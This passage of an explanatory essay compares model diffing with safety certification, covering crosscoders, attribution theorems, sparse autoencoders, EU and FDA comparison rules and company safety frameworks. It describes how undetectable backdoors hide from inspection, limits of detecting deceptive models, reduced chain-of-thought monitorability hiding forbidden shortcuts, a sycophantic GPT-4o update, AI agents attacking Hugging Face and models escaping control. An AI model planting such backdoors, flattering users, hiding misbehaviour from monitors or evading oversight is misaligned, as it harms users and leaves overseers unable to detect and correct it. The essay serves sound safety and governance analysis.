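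Even a complete list of changes may be hard to interpret without understanding the rest of the model. A programmer reviewing 50 changed lines often has to read the code around them, because a small edit can break a part of the program that nobody touched. A reviewer can't read an opaque model this way. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning and found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were barely correlated or even opposed. They suspect that fine-tuning had put old concepts to new uses. A reviewer who looked only at the features exclusive to one model would miss such changes.

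### When the models grow apart

The argument for diffing depends on the change being small. If a reviewer compared a finished chatbot with the same network before any training, the difference would be everything the model had learned, and explaining it would be no easier than explaining the chatbot.

Most real comparisons lie between this extreme and a light fine-tune. If two models share a base, reviewers can subtract their weights and study what the difference does. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, the subtraction is meaningless even when the tables of weights are the same size, because two networks can store the same concept in different places. Reviewers then have to rely on the models' replies or on a crosscoder that matches the two sets of activations. The matching introduces errors. For example, to score how exclusive a feature is, Jiralerspong and Bricken translate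 it into the other model's activations and check whether steering with it has the same effect there. A high score could mean that the feature is exclusive or that the translation was bad.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, although by the general argument closely related models should be the easiest to compare. In early experiments the method produced "mirror features", a problem that had also appeared in earlier work on crosscoders.

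### Could diffing have caught the GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic suggests that a tool like its crosscoder could have flagged the change before release, but nobody has reported testing this.

The conditions were favourable. OpenAI could compare the new model with a previous version that many people had used, and it had full access to both. Flattery tends to show up in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed to guess a secret trigger.

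For the same reasons, though, a crosscoder may not have been the best tool. The two versions were presumably closely related, and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder can work poorly on such pairs. A language model comparing both versions' replies to the same 1,000 requests might have found that one praised users more, just as Kempf and colleagues' method found the extra tables in Gemini. This would have cost much less and wouldn't have required access to the models' internals.

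Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training.

If OpenAI had found that the updated GPT-4o praised users more than the previous version, it would still have had to decide whether that was a problem. A developer who wants a warmer model could see the increase as a success. The previous version may also have flattered users too much already, and the comparison would have measured only the increase. To decide whether to release the update, OpenAI would have needed to set a limit on flattery and measure the new version against it.

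## What do the limits of interpretability do to each approach?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. An analyst who uses their methods to certify a chatbot as safe needs a complete search, because she is claiming that nothing dangerous is present. If she uses them to compare two chatbots, she needs a common vocabulary for describing both, because she is claiming that a feature in one does or doesn't correspond to a feature in the other. Current methods have trouble meeting both requirements, for different reasons.

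### Explanations that miss what a model does

Feature attribution is a popular way to explain a model's output. It scores how much each part of the input, such as a loan applicant's income, contributed to that output. A score of zero for the applicant's sex doesn't prove that the model ignores sex, though an analyst may be tempted to certify that it does.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this conclusion doesn't follow for a large family of methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In these methods, the attributions add up to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output for a baseline, such as the training data or a blank application. Researchers call this property completeness, but it doesn't mean that the method has found everything. If the model adds up a separate effect for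 each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

Suppose income is the only input, the applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Two models approve loans with these probabilities:

| Model | $0 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours higher incomes throughout | 20% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Favours incomes near $40,000 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

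Income gets an attribution of 50 − 20 = 30 points in both models, but earning more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Another model's output could be 50% at both $0 and $50,000, which makes the attribution zero, and still change sharply at $51,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, it contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant. An analyst who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. Her worst-case chance of correctly clearing a model that ignores an input and her worst-case chance of catching one that uses it add up to at most 1.

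Worst cases might be rare, so the paper also includes an experiment with ten networks trained on each of eight datasets. The experiment compared the attributions with how each network's output changed when one input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To find out whether more income would help, for example, the analyst can enter a higher income. This works without any interpretability, but, as is usual with black-box testing, she learns only about the changes she tries.

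Attributions can also make a comparison unstable. The bank in the earlier example had two equally accurate rules, one based on missed payments and the other on card balance. If the bank switches rules, a faithful ranking of the inputs has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

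### Backdoors that inspection can't find

These theorems concern explanations that summarise a model. Reading the weights themselves can also fail if somebody has deliberately hidden a fault.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company adds a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

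One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The model checks the fine details of each application for a valid signature and behaves normally if there isn't one. Forging a signature is practically impossible, so the bank can't trigger the backdoor through black-box testing. Black-box comparison with the original model also fails, because the bank couldn't feasibly find a single application on which the two models disagree.

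If the bank had the weights, it might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But another version of the backdoor works in certain simple networks whose training procedure draws the hidden weights at random. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses random numbers that contain the backdoor. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient method can then tell the model from an honestly trained one, unless it can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

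Undetectable backdoors also limit what a verifier can prove. A sound verifier must never certify a backdoored model as stable under small changes to its input. If the verifier is efficient and can't distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, it must also refuse to certify nearly all the honest ones. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new, noisier classifier instead of the original. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, but it requires the defender to know how large the attacker's changes can be.

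Shakhovska and colleagues recommend that outsiders who can't see a model's internals arrange access through audits at the developer's premises or a third party that holds the weights. Such access would expose the unused input feature in their theorem, but not a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. To guard against such a backdoor, the bank would have to certify the training process, for example by supplying the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work when a company provides only computing power. It is much harder when the company also provides the expertise, because the bank then can't say exactly what the company should have done.

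The white-box proof covers only these simple networks, not chatbots, and it assumes an attacker with a lot of control. An attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples is much weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if such an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule, a defender can reconstruct the rule from the same number of labelled examples. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure on her own examples, because a procedure that can install the rule can also learn it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no rule both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

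However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover the earlier problem of discovering that a backdoor exists, which an official faces when deciding whether to issue a certificate.

### How much of the model is enough?

Most faults in chatbots probably aren't protected by cryptography. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developer forbids. Some researchers also consider interpretability the best way to catch a deceptive model, reasoning that faking internal processes should be much harder than giving the answers examiners want.

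Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe this. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Interpretability tools miss features and explain only part of a model's behaviour. It is hard to measure how much they miss, because nobody has an independent record of what happens inside the model. Models also seem to contain many messy special-case rules, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

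Proving a negative is the problem that matters most for a certificate. Nanda asks whether analysts would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure that they hadn't overlooked a mechanism for deception. As a rough illustration, if analysts had accounted for 99.9% of the parameters in a 14-billion-parameter language model, 14 million would remain unexplained, enough for more than 1,600 of the small networks that find the largest of four numbers.

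One reader objected that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only that part and discard the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had captured more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had studied. Nanda accepted that the idea might work under a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted anyone could meet it.

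Researchers would also have trouble checking a tool meant to detect deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that testing such a tool requires examples that people are reasonably sure are genuine strategic deception. Without these examples as an anchor, in the sense used earlier, it is hard to know whether success on artificial examples would carry over to real ones.

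Nanda thinks that black-box methods are equally unable to provide near-certainty and that developers should keep interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose ordinary tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the two checks miss models independently, 3% get past both. If the models that pass the tests are also harder to catch internally, and the internal check misses 70% of them, 7% get past both. This is still better than testing alone, but the benefit shrinks as the two checks miss more of the same models.

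One such internal check is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a known concept in a model's activations. Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work. By December 2025 his team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now prefers work that researchers can test on today's models using measurable tasks. Such work can support a safety case, but it aims to show less than a certificate would.

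### One network, several explanations

Analysts can compare two models without a full account of either. But if they can describe the same network in several ways, their descriptions of two networks may differ even when the networks don't.

Suppose a network has to output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It has four internal neurons, p, q, r and s, and outputs "yes" if p − 2q + r + s is above 0.5.

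| Switches on | p (number on) | q (both on) | r (only left on) | s (only right on) | p − 2q + r + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who removes r and s gets totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The answers stay the same, so she concludes that the network checks for "at least one switch, but not both". A colleague who removes p and q instead gets the same totals, but concludes that the network checks for "left without right, or right without left". Each has found a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole without error.

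In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a real network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on this task. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that worked perfectly. They could interpret each one as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. There are so many interpretations because an analyst has to decide which values of a neuron count as "on". In the example above, p could mean "at least one switch" if the cut is between 0 and 1, or "both switches" if it is between 1 and 2.

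The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found both, in a total of 159 places. Each match passed a strict test in which changing the supposed intermediate step in the network had exactly the effect expected from the algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so models that do many things may be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over from these toy networks to language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

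The ambiguity is harmless if either explanation predicts what the network will do and lets an engineer control it, because she can use whichever is more convenient. But it does affect comparisons of mechanisms. If two analysts each picked one of the 85 circuits at random from identical copies of the network, they would pick the same one only once in 85 tries on average. Otherwise, they could report a difference between identical models. To avoid this, they need to agree beforehand on a rule for choosing among explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

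### Does a model have one list of features?

Analysts often describe a large model by training a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but covers one layer of one model. It starts from random weights set by a seed and learns a dictionary of features for that layer. If the model had one true list of features and the method found it, every seed would lead to the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed. They paired features across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the features point in identical directions and 0 means they are at right angles. Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries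 of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One dictionary contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. An analyst with only that dictionary might not have known the citation feature existed.

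This is a problem for completeness as well as comparison. Even with nine dictionaries of the same layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell only slowly as dictionaries were added, and the trend suggested it would level off above zero. Combining more dictionaries may therefore never produce a complete list of features.

An older type of sparse autoencoder also gave more consistent features, and earlier studies using that type had found over 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

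Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features on GPT-2, and found that a feature from one had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Paulo and Belrose used a different model, dictionary size and matching rule, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Most features reappeared either almost every time or hardly ever. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

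The unstable features as a group also covered much the same region of the model's activations in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the region has three dimensions, and two dictionaries describe it with these directions:

- First dictionary: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
- Second dictionary: (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Either dictionary can represent any point in the region by adding and subtracting multiples of its directions. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so an analyst who compared features one by one with a cutoff of 0.7 would find no matches.

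Gerasimov and colleagues' findings suggest that analysts should trust comparisons based on stable features or whole regions more than those based on one unstable feature. The findings are less reassuring for a certificate, because the one feature it has to rule out could be one that responds only to a rare trigger. Such a feature would also be active on very few tokens and have almost no effect on average predictions.

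A crosscoder partly avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models, though its results can also change from run to run.

### Similarity scores

An analyst who wants a single number for the similarity of two networks can't get it by comparing their weights directly, because the networks can store the same concept in different places.

Apparent similarity can come from the method rather than the models. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and got good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team that made the dictionaries that they had all started from the same seed, so the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

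Other measures compare whole layers without matching individual units. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment:

similarity = ‖Cov(B, C)‖² / (‖Cov(B, B)‖ × ‖Cov(C, C)‖)

Cov(B, C) is the table of covariances between B's activations and C's, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for identical layers and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose the activations in a layer of chatbot B vary along one direction, with a variance of 100. The same layer of chatbot C has that direction and also an unrelated one, with a variance of 1, that determines whether C refuses a request. The similarity is 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)), or 0.99995. The score is almost perfect because the measure gives the most weight to the directions that vary most, regardless of what they do. A high score is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally safe.

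### What an explanation says about the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model may not support the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) considers scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about the thing it predicts.

For example, a model may predict a disease accurately from scans, and a faithful explanation may show that it relies on a faint texture in the lungs. It doesn't follow that the texture is part of how the disease works, even if the model and the explanation are both perfect. Scientists check that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients, and they check that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check examines the mechanism of the disease. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can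 justify trusting the predictions, and that the texture can be a useful hypothesis if other theory or evidence supports it or an experiment can test it.

The argument doesn't apply to some safety claims. A faithful and complete explanation of C would be enough for an official to certify that C has no mechanism for detecting tests, because that claim is only about C. Certifying that C gives medical advice for medically sound reasons also requires medical evidence, because that claim is partly about medicine. Comparing models on their reasons requires medical evidence too, since discovering that B relies on the texture and C on the patient's age doesn't show which model has the better reason.

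### When one model's reasoning is easier to read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is an easy way to look for bad behaviour without analysing weights or activations. How much it reveals can differ from model to model. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to spot by reading the model's reasoning.

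Suppose models B and C each take a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 10,000 tasks. The shortcut appears in B's written reasoning in 80 of those tasks and in C's in only 30. An evaluator who relies on the written reasoning will conclude that C takes the shortcut less than half as often as B, although they take it equally often.

She can try to correct for this by using tasks where she knows the model took the shortcut. If C's output mentions the shortcut in 30% of those tasks, she can divide the 30 cases she found by 0.3 and estimate a total of 100. This works only if C's output mentions the shortcuts nobody has caught at the same rate. Low monitorability also weakens absolute claims, as does a monitor that misses some failures during a staged release.

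Nanda expects written reasoning to remain fairly informative on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because the model probably needs it for the intermediate steps. One reader of his post thought the models most in need of monitoring might instead reason in a form people can't read. In that case, an evaluator comparing an old model with a new one would have readable reasoning for only one of them.

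### Presence and absence

It seems to follow that comparison is easier than certification. A single verified example is enough to show that two models differ, but ruling out danger requires a search of everything. This is true, but it compares a claim that something is present with a claim that something is absent. Both approaches make both kinds of claim:

| | One verified example is enough | Requires a complete search |
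|---|---|---|
| **One model** | "C helps with some dangerous requests." | "C never helps with dangerous requests." |
| **Two models** | "C helps with a request that B refuses." | "C has no dangerous behaviour that B lacks." |

An official can refuse a certificate because of one harmful reply, just as an engineer can hold back an update because of one harmful change. But an engineer who approves the update because it made no important difference is claiming that important changes are absent. Nanda makes the same point about single models. He is more hopeful that interpretability will show that a model has bad intentions than that it will rule them out, and he thinks that failing to find any would be weak evidence of their absence.

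Differences between models also need to be verified, because two dictionaries may differ because of their seeds, and two circuits may differ because of the analysts' choices. One safeguard is to compare a model with itself first. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, 58% of the features in one Pythia dictionary had no match in another dictionary of the same model. If an analyst then compared Pythia with a revised version in the same way and found that 60% had no match, she would have almost no evidence of a real change. To confirm that a particular feature matters, she could steer the model with it.

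Comparison has one advantage when the claim is about absence, because it can make the search smaller. Suppose C has a million features, a comparison with B lists 10,000 of them as new or changed, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the dangerous features she looks at. Checking the list takes a hundredth of the work of checking them all. But if the comparison detects only 70% of real changes, she will catch a dangerous new feature 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. Checking all million features would raise this to 90%, provided that C's dictionary contains the dangerous feature.

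## How do regulators and AI developers use comparison in place of certification?

Safety regulators relied on comparison long before chatbots existed, because checking what has changed takes less work than checking everything. They may approve a new product on proof that it is no worse than one they already accept, so nobody has to establish how safe either product is.

European railways call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), it means that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means that an increase in one risk can be offset by a decrease in another. Suppose an old signalling system leads to three deaths a decade in collisions and one at level crossings,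 and its replacement would lead to one in collisions and two at level crossings. The replacement passes because total deaths fall from four to three, even though deaths at level crossings double.

Railway engineers also have an absolute rule, called minimum endogenous mortality. It takes the yearly death rate of older children, the safest age group, as 2 in 10,000 and allows a new technical system to add at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers can apply GAMAB without such a figure, but only if the new system has a predecessor.

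Britain's draft safety principles from June 2026 would require authorised driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*). This is a higher bar than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk. Developers would also have to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which limits the trade-offs that GAMAB allows.

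### Medical devices

Medical devices reach the American market in two main ways. For the riskiest devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval, in which the maker must show with scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through clearance, also called the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the device less safe or effective.

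A predicate, the device a new medical device is compared with, may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. The oldest device in such a chain may have been sold before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, so the FDA may never have fully reviewed it.

By the end of 2024, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,000 entries. Well over nine in ten had come through clearance, and most read scans.

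Recalls give some idea of how well clearance by comparison works. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 over faults that could cause serious illness or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had gone through clearance and 21 through approval. Because far more devices go through clearance, these counts don't show that a cleared device is more likely to be dangerous.

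Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found better evidence of a weakness in comparison itself. Devices were about six times as likely to undergo the most serious class of recall if their predicates had. This may be partly because some kinds of device are dangerous whatever their predicate, but inherited flaws would produce the same pattern.

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Nearly all AI devices are authorised through the same route, so there is no large group of fully approved ones to compare them with.

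### The European rule for similar models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or launch a large cyberattack. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows them to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

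A provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must either have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. It automatically meets this condition for its own models, and for any other model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

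The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on light-weight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, are no higher than the reference model's. The provider may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
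- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk, and has no other reason to think it is materially higher.

The Code treats ability as a sign of danger, so a high benchmark score counts against the new model. This makes sense for weapons, since a chatbot that knows less virology than its predecessor is presumably less useful to someone who wants to spread a disease. It makes less sense for the risk of losing control of a model, because a weaker model could be more inclined to deceive its users and the benchmarks would not show this.

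Equal scores also don't establish that two models are equally capable. Suppose both models score 60% on the same 500 virology questions, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the new model could be almost 4 points better. The Code calls for providers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A provider who took this seriously would want a longer test or a new model that scored clearly lower.

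Qualifying mainly reduces outside scrutiny:

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model for the risk | Not required |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Update the report on a leading model every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
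| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The provider still has to set measurable risk levels and show that the new model's risks are acceptable with a margin of safety. It also has to explain to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, why both models meet the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The provider therefore uses the comparison to determine how much checking a model gets, but must still make an absolute judgement about whether the model may go on sale.

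The rule shares one weakness with American device law. A model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, much as a device from 1975 can serve as a predicate. The Code seems stricter about chains of comparisons. It requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped parts of it can't serve as the reference for the next one.

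The Code also exempts providers from its security rules for any model less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the idea of safer models "a pretty broad ranging clause" and says it is one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models.

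The Code is still in use. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of another of that chapter's commitments.

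According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, which a provider can skip if its model qualifies as similarly safe. In November, three civil-society groups and several researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Their worry applies strongly to the rule on similarly safe models, because the provider runs the benchmarks, decides that its model qualifies, and is then excused from letting outsiders test it.

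### Marginal risk and its baselines

AI companies usually describe their own comparisons in terms of marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk under the baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose analysts estimate a 2.1% yearly chance of a certain catastrophic attack once a company releases its new model.

| Baseline | Chance of the attack under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
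|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.0% | 1.1 points |
| Only the models available in 2023 | 1.3% | 0.8 points |
| The company's own last model | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

The company could truthfully report that its model more than doubles the risk or that it barely changes it.

Williams and colleagues think that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability. A comparison can be informative even when nobody knows that probability. For example, researchers could give volunteers a harmless stand-in for a weapons task and find that 5% succeed with an internet search and 10% with the model's help.

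This argument supports ratios better than differences. In the example, the model doubles the chance of success however many people try to build a weapon, but the number of extra weapons depends on how many try. With one attempt a decade, the model adds 0.05 successes, and with 100 it adds five. A company that wants to call the added risk small therefore still needs an absolute estimate of how many attempts there will be.

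### What company frameworks allow

The baseline that worries Williams and colleagues is the competitor's model. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. At least six of these referred to such a baseline, openly or by implication:

| Company | Provision in force in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
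| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a risk as critical only if the harm would not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
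| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

These provisions had grown over time. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause has the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

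Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) went further, with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reasoning. The old policy committed Anthropic to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused to build safeguards and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

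The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic (2026) points out in a list of the policy's versions that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

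The change also reverses the effect of not knowing what a rival does. Under the old clause, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a competitor lacked them, whereas under the new one, the stricter recommendations don't bind Anthropic until it is confident that competitors follow them. Rivals reveal little about their safeguards, so Anthropic will often be unsure, and it will then be held only to the weaker commitment. Anthropic's own plans apply in either case, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

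Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the original text read as unconditional, and that making the policy conditional is a massive change. They are partly talking about different things, because Anthropic was never strictly bound by a policy it could rewrite, but it did have to rewrite the policy in public before it could do less than it required.

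### Why matching a rival can still add risk

A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival has to know how capable and how well protected the rival's model is. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold. For a competitor's model, it would have to rely on public reports, which may be incomplete or exaggerated, and on the model's behaviour, which doesn't reveal every safeguard. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to conclude that its rival is careless.

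The European rule largely avoids this problem, because a rival's closed model would normally fail the test of knowing enough about the reference.

Even with perfect information, comparing models with each other would not be enough to limit harm, because some harms grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose companies A and B each have ten million users. In a year, a chatbot with weak safeguards contributes to a suicide attempt by 5 in every million users, and one with strong safeguards by 1 in every million. If A's safeguards are weak and B's are strong, there are 60 cases, 50 from A and 10 from B. If B weakens its safeguards to match A's, the total rises by two thirds to 100, even though B's model is no worse than A's.

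The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get what he wants from A, weaker safeguards at B may change little. But he has to know that A's model will help him, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models can have complementary strengths. The argument is weaker for their example of a model that escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. This figure doesn't account for any harm two escaped models might do together.

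Small increases can also accumulate, as in the earlier example of monthly updates, and percentage increases compound. Suppose a company allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the one before. After ten such releases,

1.1¹⁰ = 2.59

so the latest model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original, although every release met the rule.

Rival developers can cause the same drift. If each company uses the others as its baseline, one careless developer lowers the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival slows this, but its safeguards could still weaken as the rival's do. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, prevents this drift.

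### Does a rival's recklessness excuse anything?

Some would say that a developer isn't excused for releasing a dangerous model even if a competitor has already released one and another would add almost nothing to the risk. Williams and colleagues observe that it is hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

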